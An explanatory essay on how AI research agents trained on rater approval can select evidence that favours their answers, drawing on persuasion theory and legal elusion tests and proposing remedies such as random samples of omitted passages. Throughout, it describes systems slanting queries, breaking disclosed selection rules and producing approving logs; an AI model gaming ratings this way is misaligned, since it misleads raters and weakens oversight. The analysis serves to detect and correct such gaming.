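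Selected evidence creates the same problem. Suppose the rater would object to a system that picks passages because they agree with its answer, but she never suspects that this one does. Her ratings then don't show how strongly she would object. To learn this, the developer would have to include some displays in which she can see that the system left out opposing passages.

The method also assumes that the developer knows what raters believe, which Lang and Forré say is unrealistic. They show that a broader model is sufficient if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models. Their results are theoretical, and the experiments on selection suggest that a single belief model would fit raters badly. For example, if a sophisticated rater gives the display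 6.15 and the developer assumes she is naive, he will correct for selection a second time and record about 4.3.

Telling raters the rule could make their ratings harder to interpret. If they don't know it, most will probably take the passages at face value, which is wrong but fairly predictable. If they do know it, some will correct for the selection fully, some partly and some not at all, and the developer has to work out how much each rater corrected.

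## Disclosing the selection procedure and keeping to it

Participants in the selection experiments could trust what the experimenters told them. The sender's pool really held 50 balls, and the computer left out numbers by the rule the participants had studied. A rater who reads a developer's account of how an AI system picks its passages can't be as sure, because the account may omit something important or the system may not follow it.

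### What a disclosure can contain

A developer could disclose the queries, the search engine, the number of passages found, the ranking criteria, any instructions about opposing evidence, the training objective, or a log of every step. Disclosing an item helps the rater if it changes the display ratio, or at least the odds she assigns to the possible selection rules. The table applies this test to the running example, in which all three shown passages support the claim and the rater starts from the face-value reading of 0.889.

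| What the developer discloses | Probability that the claim is true | What the rater still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "We show the three most supportive of ten passages" | 0.615 | Whether the system really does this |
| "We found ten passages" | 0.137 to 0.999 | How the system picked three of them |
| "We searched for 'evidence that' the claim is true and show all three results" | 0.587 | How far the query slants the results |
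| "We found ten passages and always include one that doesn't support the claim, if there is one" | 0.999 | Whether the system really does this |
| "We rank passages by relevance" | 0.889, unchanged | Relevance to what |
| "We use this search engine" | 0.889, unchanged | What its index leaves out |

Telling evaluators that passages are "ranked by relevance" gives them no reason to read the evidence differently, because the phrase is true of very different systems. Taking the passages at face value may be about right if they were ranked by relevance to the question, but not if they were ranked by relevance to an answer the system had already drafted. A developer could fix this by adding a few words to say what the passages have to be relevant to.

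The instruction to include opposing evidence has the largest effect. If the system follows it, three supporting passages can appear only when all ten support the claim, which is 1,024 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. But the rater will nearly always see two supporting passages and one that doesn't support the claim. Her probability that the claim is true should then be only 0.538, because most pools of ten contain such a mixture whether the claim is true or false. She learns little from the required mixture unless she also knows how many of the ten passages were on each side.

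Knowing the training objective affects her estimate only by changing how likely she thinks each selection rule is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the system showed a whole pool of three passages and that it picked the best three of ten. The claim then has a probability of 0.651. Learning that the developer trained the system on rater approval might make her 90% sure, before she looks at the passages, that it picks the best three of ten. Her probability for the claim then falls only to 0.620, because seeing three supporting passages had already made that rule the more likely one. Published objectives also tend to be vague. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, write that Google trained its research agent to reduce hallucinations and "maximize report quality", which could mean rewarding a fair selection of evidence or a convincing one.

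### What research agents show their users

Current products disclose their research plans more readily than their rules for selecting evidence. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that users can review and edit the agent's plan before it starts, and can ask it to give more weight to certain websites. The finished report comes with a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. According to release notes quoted by MacRumors (2026), users can also follow the research and redirect it partway through.

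According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user also gets a plan she can edit and can choose sources, such as Google Search or her own email, but the instructions don't mention a record of queries or steps. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a setting that lets developers approve the plan before research begins, and another that adds summaries of the model's thinking, which are the model's own account of its work.

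A plan affects the display ratio only if it covers how the agent will treat evidence against its answer. An editable plan at least lets a user add "look for evidence against this", and a user who has asked for more weight on certain sites knows about that slant. A contractor who compares two finished answers has neither advantage, so the activity history is more useful to her than the plan if it shows which pages the agent read but didn't cite.

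### Intentions, actions and reasons

A developer can publish the exact instructions given to a model and still mislead raters, because the model may not follow them. For example, a model may be told to include a passage that doesn't support the claim. A rater who sees three supporting passages and is certain that the model obeys will give the claim a probability of 0.999. If she is 90% sure that it obeys and thinks it otherwise shows the best three of ten passages, the probability should be 0.628, rising only to 0.720 if she is 99% sure.

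The figure drops so far because three supporting passages are extremely rare under the stated rule and common under the other. In the 90% case, seeing them should make her about 97% sure that the system has broken its rule. The stronger a disclosed rule makes the evidence look, the more certain she has to be that the system follows it.

A log of actions avoids this difficulty because it records what the system did, but it doesn't record why. Suppose an agent opened ten pages and quoted three. It may have dropped the other seven because they disagreed with its answer or because they repeated the same facts, and the log would be identical in both cases. The reason matters to the rater because she needs to know what the agent would have quoted if the pages had said something different, and a single run can't show her that.

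### Why persuasion theory assumes a binding rule

The standard model of persuasion assumes that the person judging the evidence already knows how it was selected. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and what tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes guilt 50% likely, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

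The judge has to know which investigation the prosecutor chose, because she needs the figure 3/7 to work out what the result means. The prosecutor also has to be unable to change the report afterward, and this benefits him. If he could change it, he would report an incriminating result every time, so the report would tell the judge nothing and she would acquit everyone.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, as she would by acquitting every defendant without one. Similarly, a rater who knows the rule won't overrate the evidence if the system keeps to it, but the evidence may still be useless to her if whoever chose the rule wanted only her approval.

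Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where someone other than the sender enforces the rule. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

They also show that the sender doesn't have to promise to reveal everything. If the judge knows which investigation the sender ran, and he can't fake the result, letting him conceal it doesn't change the outcome, because she will treat silence as bad news. This suggests that raters need an account of the search more than a promise to show all the results. But it depends on the reader being suspicious of silence, and in the urn game people made their largest errors when the sender showed nothing.

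### When the sender can break the rule

Later work examines how much of this still holds without a binding rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) models a sender who runs experiments in private and shows only the results he likes. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. The sender can't fake a result, but nothing else restrains him.

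In one of their examples, a seller's product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the customer will adopt it only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. Good products always pass the seller's test, and bad ones pass one time in five. After each test, there is an even chance that the seller can run another. He runs as many as he can and shows the customer a pass if he gets one. Under this procedure, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time. A pass therefore makes the product 75% likely to be good, compared with 83% if he could run only one test. The customer adopts it because 75% just meets the threshold.

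Arieli and Stewart prove that under fairly general conditions the sender can do just as well this way as with a binding rule. In this example, the customer again gains nothing on average from the evidence. She reaches the right figure only because she knows how many tests sellers can usually run and predicts that this seller will show his best result. A rater needs similar knowledge about an AI system, whether or not anyone has made a promise.

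In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show that the receiver most needs to know how many extra experiments the sender can run. The sender in their model announces one public experiment and can then run more in private. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender's freedom to hide results makes no difference, because he can run that many uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that he has hidden nothing. If she is unsure of the maximum, any set of published results might be incomplete, and the sender may be unable to convince her otherwise.

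An enforced limit on retrieval could do the same for raters. If they know that the software stops every search at ten passages, a system that lists ten has shown them everything it retrieved. The software must actually enforce the limit, because a rule alone may not be followed. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were legally due in 2018 and 2019, which found that only 40.9% were reported on time.

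Sometimes outsiders can observe only how often a sender uses each message. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, give the example of a car dealer who promises to pass all his good cars and 3/7 of his bad ones. Since 30% of the cars are good, he should pass 60% of them overall. But he could fail every good car, pass bad ones in their place, and still pass 60%. If he values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, he gains by cheating, so buyers can't trust his grades at all. A school that grades its students in the same way doesn't gain by cheating if it would rather place strong students in jobs than weak ones.

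A system trained purely on approval gets the same reward whether the approved claim is true or false. Lin and Liu show that any disclosure policy is credible for such a sender, because it gains nothing by swapping which cases get which message. But training gives the system no reason to avoid such swaps either. The result also assumes that someone monitors how often each message is sent. If nobody does, the system can show three supporting passages more often.

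### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people behave when a promise is only partly binding. In their experiment, 384 New York University students played a game in which a computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

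The sender first announced a rule, which gave the chance of each message for each ball color. He then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The message came from the announced rule with a probability that both players knew, and otherwise from the revised one. In half of the treatments he could lie about the color, and in the others he could only tell the truth or send a neutral message that revealed nothing directly.

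The table gives the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses a perfect receiver would have made, so it measures how much the senders revealed.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying possible, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying possible, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Lying impossible, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lying impossible, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

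When senders could lie, their messages were informative only if the announced rule was likely to apply. In the 80% treatment, the announced rules averaged 0.43 on this measure and the revised rules averaged 0.02. Receivers seem to have understood this. They guessed red more often when a fully binding rule made the message stronger evidence for red, but they hardly responded to the rule when it applied only 20% of the time.

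Where senders couldn't lie, commitment had the opposite effect. A sender who is free to revise his rule will reveal every red ball, so a neutral message means blue. If the rule is binding, his best plan is to send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A neutral message is then equally likely to mean red or blue, so the receiver may as well guess red. The students' behavior shifted in this direction, but less than the theory predicts.

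An AI system whose quotations must match their sources can omit evidence but can't invent quotations, so it seems closer to the treatments without lying. Making such a system keep to a rule designed to win approval could therefore leave raters with less information than imposing no rule. The comparison is loose, however, because a genuine quotation doesn't settle whether a claim is true in the way that a truthful message in the game settles the ball's color. A system with a false claim can usually find something to quote, so raters can't rely on it to stay silent when its claim is false.

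### A rule that training keeps changing

Researchers who apply persuasion theory to AI can assume that the sender will keep to its rule for choosing signals. In Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, a small language model advises a larger one on mathematics and programming problems by sending it a signal based on seven pieces of information about each problem. With GPT-2, an old and very small model, as the adviser, the larger models improved by an average of 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in programming.

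The theory requires the adviser to commit to a strategy and announce it, so Bai and colleagues state that their adviser does both. They describe nothing that would hold it to the announced strategy. This may do little harm in their setting, because they train the adviser to improve the larger model's answers. It would be riskier if a human rater judged the evidence and the system earned more reward when she overrated it.

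The adviser's strategy is also a neural network, and training changes it. The same is true of an AI system that learns from raters. Suppose a developer finds that the system shows the three most supportive of five passages and tells the raters so. The raters then correctly give the claim in the running example a probability of 0.807. Later updates lead the system to pick its three passages from ten. The raters still see the original statement, which was true when the developer made it, but the correct probability is now 0.615.

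A disclosure that affects ratings also affects what the system learns. Two versions of a system might both tell raters, accurately, how many passages they found and how they chose the three on display. The first version finds ten with a neutral query and shows the three most supportive. The second searches for "evidence that" the claim is true, finds three and shows them all. Without the disclosure, a rater who takes passages at face value gives both claims a probability of 0.889, and training favors neither version. With the disclosure, she lowers the first to 0.615 but leaves the second at 0.889. Training then favors the second version, although its evidence justifies only 0.587.

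The disclosure has moved the selection from the choice of passages, which it covers, to the choice of queries, which it doesn't. Developers do train agents to choose queries. Haas and Basu Mallick describe using reinforcement learning for searches in which the agent writes queries, reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. The claim that disclosure would push selection into the queries is a prediction from the incentives. The earlier finding that training on approval led evaluators to accept more wrong answers makes it plausible, but that experiment didn't involve disclosures.

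### Three possible remedies

A developer could measure the selection rule of one dated version of an AI, state that rule, and withdraw the statement when the next version replaces that version. Google already dates the names of its research agents. The tutorial *Mastering Google's Interactions API* uses "deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025", and Google's later documentation uses "deep-research-preview-04-2026". During training, raters could judge answers from a frozen copy while the statement about that copy is still true.

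This requires a new measurement for every copy. The search index and the web can still change, so a statement about which passages the model prefers should stay accurate longer than one about how many it usually finds.

The program that carries out the searches can log each query and each returned passage, so the model can't misreport them. The model can still learn to produce logs that raters like, which isn't always bad. If raters reward answers whose logs include a search for opposing evidence, the model will run more of these searches, and some will turn up real objections. But it could also learn to run them and ignore the results.

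The log also has to cover every attempt, and WebGPT's best version made 64 for each answer. Suppose each attempt independently finds three passages with a neutral query and shows them all, and the reward model picks an attempt with three supporting passages if it can. A complete and accurate log of only the chosen attempt would seem to justify a probability of 0.889 that the claim is true. But even if the claim is false, at least one of the 64 attempts will find three supporting passages 83% of the time, so the correct probability is 0.547.

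**Keeping the disclosure out of the reward.** The raters whose judgments train the model could see only the answer and its passages, while a separate group used the disclosure to audit the system. The model would then gain nothing by making the disclosure look good. But the raters would again take the passages at face value, and training would reward the selection that the disclosure was supposed to correct. Letting the raters use the disclosure could correct the reward, but training would then push the model to make the disclosure look good.

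A developer could instead split the information, using the number of passages and attempts to correct the ratings and a measure of how slanted the queries are only for audits. If the queries become more slanted as the corrected ratings rise, the developer has detected a change in how the AI selects evidence. This works only until someone uses the audit results to decide which version to keep, because the results then become part of the selection pressure too.

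### Choosing a rule that people can ignore

Even an accurate disclosure doesn't help a rater who doesn't use it. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that knows many facts about a case but can show a reader only a few. They compare sophisticated readers, who account for how the algorithm chose the facts, with naive readers, who don't. The algorithm's designer and the reader want the same thing, so the designer isn't trying to mislead. Errors can still arise because the algorithm can show only a few facts, or because the reader misunderstands why it chose them.

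In a version of one of their examples, the first of two numbers is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm can reveal only one number. It reveals the first if the sum is odd and the second if the sum is even. A reader who knows this rule can always work out both numbers. If the algorithm reveals that the first is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second is 0. A naive reader guesses 4.5 for the second number whenever the algorithm reveals the first, and is off by 4.5 each time. Her average squared error is 10.25, but it would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always revealed the second number.

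Designing a rule for naive readers can also be a mistake if the readers are sophisticated, because the rule may not use inferences they could have made. Guo and Spiess still recommend designing for naive readers. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is computationally intractable in general, even when the algorithm can show only one fact, and the resulting rules tend to be strange and hard to explain.

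One simulation tested simple rules for choosing which facts to show naive readers, using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also produced less error than showing all 43 available facts, because some true facts led the simulated readers to wrong conclusions about other features of the home.

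These results depend on the shared goal, which a system trained on approval may not have. A developer who wants accurate ratings can still apply the idea by choosing a selection rule that makes it correct to take the evidence at face value. In the running example, a rater who sees the three most supportive of ten passages judges 57% of claims correctly if she ignores the disclosed rule and 69% if she uses it perfectly. If the system instead shows three of the ten at random, she judges 72% correctly in either case.

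## Showing raters a random sample of the passages left out

Passages drawn at random may have little to do with the question. A developer could instead let the system choose its three passages as before, then have a program add a few at random from those the system found but didn't show. The rater would then see the system's best case along with a fair sample of what it left out.

### Four of the other seven

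In the running example, a rater who knows that her three supporting passages are the best of ten gives the claim a probability of 0.615. A program then draws four of the seven remaining passages at random, and none of them supports the claim.

Any other supporting passages must be among the three she still hasn't seen, so the pool contains three to six supporting passages. For each possible number, she needs the chance that the pool contains that many and the chance that a random draw of four leftovers would then miss every supporting one. There are 35 ways to draw four of the seven leftovers. If the pool has four supporting passages, only one is a leftover, and 15 of the 35 possible draws miss it.

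| Supporting passages in the pool | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Chance that four draws miss the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.2668 | 35/35 |
| 4 | 0.1115 | 0.2001 | 15/35 |
| 5 | 0.2007 | 0.1029 | 5/35 |
| 6 | 0.2508 | 0.0368 | 1/35 |

She multiplies each chance by the figure in the last column and adds up the rows:

$$\frac{0.0425 + 0.1115\cdot\frac{15}{35} + 0.2007\cdot\frac{5}{35} + 0.2508\cdot\frac{1}{35}}{0.2668 + 0.2001\cdot\frac{15}{35} + 0.1029\cdot\frac{5}{35} + 0.0368\cdot\frac{1}{35}} \approx \frac{0.126}{0.368} \approx 0.342$$

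The claim's probability is therefore 0.342/1.342, or 0.255. Without the sample she would have accepted this claim, and now she should reject it.

The same calculation gives the other results in the next table. The last column is for a rater who ignores selection and treats all seven passages as random draws.

| Sampled leftovers that support the claim | How often this happens | Correct probability | Probability if she ignores selection |
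|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 31% | 0.255 | 0.460 |
| 1 of 4 | 30% | 0.607 | 0.749 |
| 2 of 4 | 24% | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| 3 of 4 | 13% | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| 4 of 4 | 3% | 0.989 | 0.992 |

A rater who knows only the rule gives every claim with three supporting passages the same 0.615 probability of being true, because she knows how the system chooses passages but not what else it found for each claim. A random sample of the passages left out helps her tell these claims apart. If half of all claims are true, seeing two of these passages raises the share of claims she judges correctly from 69% to 76%, four raise it to 81%, and all seven raise it to 84%. Seeing only one doesn't change her verdict, because even if it fails to support the claim, her probability is still 0.509 and she accepts the claim.

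Raters who ignore selection gain even more from the sample. Their probabilities are too high in every row of the table, but always on the same side of 0.5 as the correct ones, so they also judge 81% of claims correctly, up from 57% without the sample. Enke's participants often forgot about numbers they couldn't see, and the sample shows raters some of the missing evidence.

A sample can also reveal that the system broke its selection rule. Suppose the developer has promised that the system will show an unsupportive passage whenever it finds one. If the system shows three supporting passages and the sample of omitted passages contains an unsupportive one, the rater knows that the system didn't follow the rule. The rater still needs a rough idea of how often passages support true claims and how often they support false ones.

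### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already sample what a search has left out. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, point out that the side holding the documents searches them, and the requesting side can't see them. The searching side uses keywords or software to find likely documents and sets aside the rest, often hundreds of thousands.

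In an *elusion test*, someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. If $x$ of $n$ sampled documents are relevant and the discard pile holds $M$ documents, the search missed an estimated

$$M \times \frac{x}{n}$$

relevant documents. The fraction $x/n$ is the elusion rate. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists, reviewers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383 from a pile of 100,000. The estimate is about 1,300 missed documents. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.4% to 3%, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 400 to 3,000.

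If the sample contains no relevant documents, the estimate is zero, but the search may still have missed some. When a share $p$ of the pile is relevant, the probability that $n$ random draws include no relevant documents is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So if $n$ draws include no relevant documents, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*.

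For 1,600 draws, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.19%. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives 0.23% for the same sample because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the limit. In a pile of 600,000 documents, 0.19% is more than 1,100 documents.

The rule of three is an approximation for large samples. For four draws with no hits, an exact calculation puts the upper limit at 53%, so four passages are too few to estimate an unknown rate well. But the rater in the running example only has to decide between two known rates, 0.6 and 0.3, and a few passages can be enough for that.

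### Deal Genius v. O2COOL

Philip Favro's 2023 ruling in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows how easily people can misread an elusion test. Favro was a special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case. The companies were in a patent dispute over what the law firm Sidley calls a neck-worn portable cooling fan, and O2COOL suspected that Deal Genius had failed to hand over relevant emails.

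In March 2023, Deal Genius repeated some of its searches, handed over 54 documents, and then ran an elusion test. It read a sample of 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the discard pile and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

O2COOL then asked for one more search of the pile, for documents that mentioned necks, fans and either of two named people. The search returned 28 documents, and Deal Genius judged them all relevant. None had been in the sample. A broader search that didn't require a mention of necks returned 18 more unique documents, which Deal Genius refused to review. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them and hand over any relevant ones.

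The sample had already implied that the search missed a lot:

$$590{,}706 \times \frac{2}{2{,}397} \approx 493$$

An exact 95% interval runs from about 60 to about 1,780 documents. Favro estimated roughly 530, using the rounded rate of 0.08% and a later count of the pile, which had grown to 662,502 documents. The unrounded rate would have given him 553.

The 28 new documents are weak evidence against the test's reliability, though Favro thought they raised doubts about it because the sample had contained none of them. A random sample of 2,397 had an 89% chance of missing all 28, and finding 28 relevant documents is unsurprising when an estimated 493 had been missed. The sample seems to have worked, but expressing the result as a rate of 0.08% made hundreds of missed documents look like almost none.

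He had better grounds for ordering the second search. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how much a search missed, but a poor way to find the missed documents. Someone reading the pile at random would have had to read about 1,200 documents to find each relevant one, while every document from O2COOL's first search was relevant.

### Criticisms of elusion tests

Grossman and Cormack argue that an elusion rate is not useful by itself. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%. Judging a search requires comparing the number of relevant documents it missed with the number it found. In the ACEDS example, if the search found 30,000 relevant documents, 5 relevant documents in the sample of 383 mean that it found between 91% and 99% of them. If it found only 4,000, the same sample implies that it found between 57% and 91%.

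Lawyers also tend to misunderstand the margin of error. They often sample about 2,400 documents because that gives a margin of two percentage points. But Grossman and Cormack explain that the margin is 2% of the whole pile, not 2% of the relevant documents. For Deal Genius, it would have been plus or minus about 11,800 documents, far more than the number the sample was meant to estimate.

The sample also covers only one stage at which a review can lose relevant documents. In many reviews, software picks out likely documents for people to read, and the readers sometimes reject relevant ones. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which sampling only the unread documents suggests that a review found 76% of the relevant ones. Sampling the accepted and rejected documents too lowers the figure to 37%. The article also describes a June 2026 study by the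 law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test implied that a review had found every relevant document, but an expert who read a sample of the whole collection estimated that it had found 64%. Courts in two recent cases, one involving Uber and one about insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

Who reads the sample also matters. Deal Genius reviewed the documents it had left out itself, although it had an obvious interest in finding nothing relevant. Grossman and Cormack recommend mixing documents from every pile and giving them to an independent reviewer who doesn't know which pile each came from, because knowing this influences people whatever their motives.

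### Drawing the sample for a rater

A random sample of the leftover passages can't include anything the search never found, so a rater who sees it has the same problem as a lawyer who samples only the unread documents. Suppose the system used the slanted "evidence that" query, which finds support with probability 0.9 for true claims and 0.8 for false ones, and all four sampled leftovers support the claim. A rater who assumes a neutral query will give the claim a probability of 0.989, when the correct figure is 0.667. If the claim is false, all seven passages will support it 27% of the time with the slanted query, compared with 0.05% with the neutral one. The sample has made the rater more confident and less accurate, and training on her ratings would reward the slanted query.

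Targeted searches can help here, as they did in the fan case. A program could search for evidence against the claim and show the rater what it finds. She shouldn't count these passages as part of the random sample, because the query slants them against the claim. But if the program found a serious objection that never entered the system's pool, that would show the original search was too narrow.

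In a large pool, most of the leftover passages may have nothing to do with the claim. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that Asta typically retrieved about 250 passages per report, while two of the reports cited 9 and 42 papers. Suppose only ten of 250 passages are relevant and the system shows three of them. Four random draws from the other 247 will miss all seven remaining relevant passages 89% of the time. A rater who then concludes that four passages failed to support the claim will become skeptical for no good reason. She needs to mark irrelevant passages separately from those that address the claim but don't support it.

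Sampling from the highest-ranked leftovers reduces this waste. If the seven relevant leftovers are all among the top 20, four random draws from those 20 will miss all seven only 15% of the time. The leftovers should be ranked by relevance to the question, since ranking them by relevance to the draft answer could push opposing passages to the bottom. One or two of the draws could come from the rest of the pool.

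The model shouldn't draw the sample itself. A model trained on approval has an incentive to pick passages that agree with its answer, and even without that incentive, models are bad at choosing randomly. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random on each request, with equal probability. Over 1,024 requests, each model inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who always chose it would succeed at least 96.6% of the time. If the inspections were truly random, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Another model, Qwen3, with its reasoning turned off, chose 42 every time when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. Larger models had the same problem.

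Gu and colleagues found that strong models can draw a random sample if someone supplies a random number, but an ordinary program can both generate the number and draw the sample. The program should draw only after the search software has recorded the pool. Otherwise, a model that knew the program would pick the second, fifth and eighth leftover passages could put agreeable ones in those positions.

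The program could also shuffle the three chosen passages with the four sampled ones and ask the rater whether each supports the claim before revealing which ones the system chose. The rater would then judge all seven passages by the same standard. This would be a small version of the blind review that Grossman and Cormack recommend.

Reading the sampled passages adds time to each rating. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people given ten Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, took 2.53 minutes per claim. At that pace, four more passages would add about a minute. But 1,880 words in 2.53 minutes is far faster than most people read, so many participants must have skimmed. Reading four such passages carefully would probably take about three minutes. The legal reviewers whom Oard and Webber describe typically spent a few minutes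 on each document. Three extra minutes per answer is a real expense when contractors compare thousands of answers, though it is still less than the ten minutes assumed earlier for checking whether an answer is true.

### Full lists and opposing passages

A developer could give the rater a list of every source the system read but didn't use, or show her the strongest passage against the answer. The table compares both options with a random sample for cases where all three chosen passages support the claim. The last column covers all claims, half of them true, and assumes a rater who knows the rule.

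| What the rater reads besides the three chosen passages | Probability that the claim is true | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 69% |
| One opposing passage, if there is one | 0.614, or 0.999 if there is none | 69% |
| Four random leftovers | 0.255 to 0.989 | 81% |
| All seven leftovers | 0.137 to 0.999 | 84% |

The opposing passage barely changes her estimate, because nearly every pool of ten contains one. The example understates the value of this method because it counts passages without weighing them. One notice that a journal has retracted the key study can outweigh nine passages that cite it. A random sample of four from a large pool would probably miss that notice, but someone looking for the strongest objection might find it. The objection should come from someone other than the system that wrote the answer, because a system optimized for approval would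 benefit from showing a weak one.

A full list is the most informative if the rater reads everything on it, which is practical for seven passages but not for 247. For larger pools, the list is mainly useful because the rater can draw her own sample of four passages from it and doesn't have to trust the developer's program.

OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool describes a "sources" field that returns every web address the model consulted, often more than it cites. Developers have to request this field, and it isn't available through the company's older Chat Completions interface. A developer could remove the cited pages and draw a random sample from the rest, but someone would still have to open the pages and find the relevant passages. According to Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro*, Google's research agent shows its search steps and ends its exported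 reports with a list of works cited. ChatGPT's research agent keeps an activity history. None of these features draws a random sample or picks out the strongest opposing passage.

A list of unused sources can itself be selective. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from systems that search the web. Perplexity's Sonar models logged a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited a median of five. In the logs of OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the pages read and the pages cited matched almost perfectly, but 7% of the pages these models cited didn't appear in their logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed most of the unused pages from the logs, though the models may also have cited some pages from memory.

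Those answers date from spring 2025, and OpenAI now describes its list as complete. Anyone can repeat part of the check by looking for cited pages that are missing from the list. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research agents, identifies listed sources that an answer never cites and calculates the fewest sources needed to support all the answer's supported statements. Neither check can reveal a page that the system read, didn't cite and left off the list.

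### What user studies have tested

Nobody seems to have tested showing raters a random sample of the passages left out, but two experiments tested related displays. Si and colleagues came close to testing the full pool when they asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw the ten retrieved paragraphs, a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

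People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation took less than half as long to read. But when it was wrong, people who relied on it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had the paragraphs. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models and so was wrong more often than they would be. But a newer model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the paragraphs would still be worth having.

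Arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept a wrong explanation, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the paragraphs. One reason may be that ChatGPT also had to argue against true claims, which led to some bad objections. In one example, it cited proposals for future missions to dispute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. Reasons to doubt an answer can still be useful when people trust the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which evidence for alternatives to the AI's prediction reduced over-reliance more than evidence for the prediction did.

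The second experiment, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), tested an interface that breaks an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims. The interface marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used it for one editing task and an ordinary interface with citations for another. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they were just as confident in their finished work and changed about as much of the AI's text. The researchers were working under time pressure, and several found the screen cluttered.

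For raters, the drop in trust may matter more than the lack of editing, since raters judge the text rather than fix it. But they need to trust wrong answers less than right ones, and a general loss of trust would lower the scores of both. The interface also showed unsupported claims and omissions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A test for raters would have to add only the passages left out, use answers already known to be right or wrong, and measure whether the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers grows.

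## The model's own account of which evidence it used

The model could add a sentence about how it used its evidence, such as "I based this answer on passages 2 and 5" or "I showed these three because they were the most relevant of the ten I found". A rater can read this sentence in seconds, while reading extra passages takes minutes per answer. The sentence also costs the developer almost nothing.

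These sentences make different kinds of claims. An *influence claim* names the passages that affected the answer, while a *selection claim* gives the reason the system showed these passages and left out others. Raters mostly need selection claims. In the running example, even if the model did base its answer on all three passages it shows, the rater doesn't know whether they were all it found or the best of ten. Nearly all the experiments, however, test influence claims.

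### Removing a passage to see whether it mattered

*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. A rater can check for support by reading the passage. To check whether the passage caused the statement, researchers remove or alter it, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

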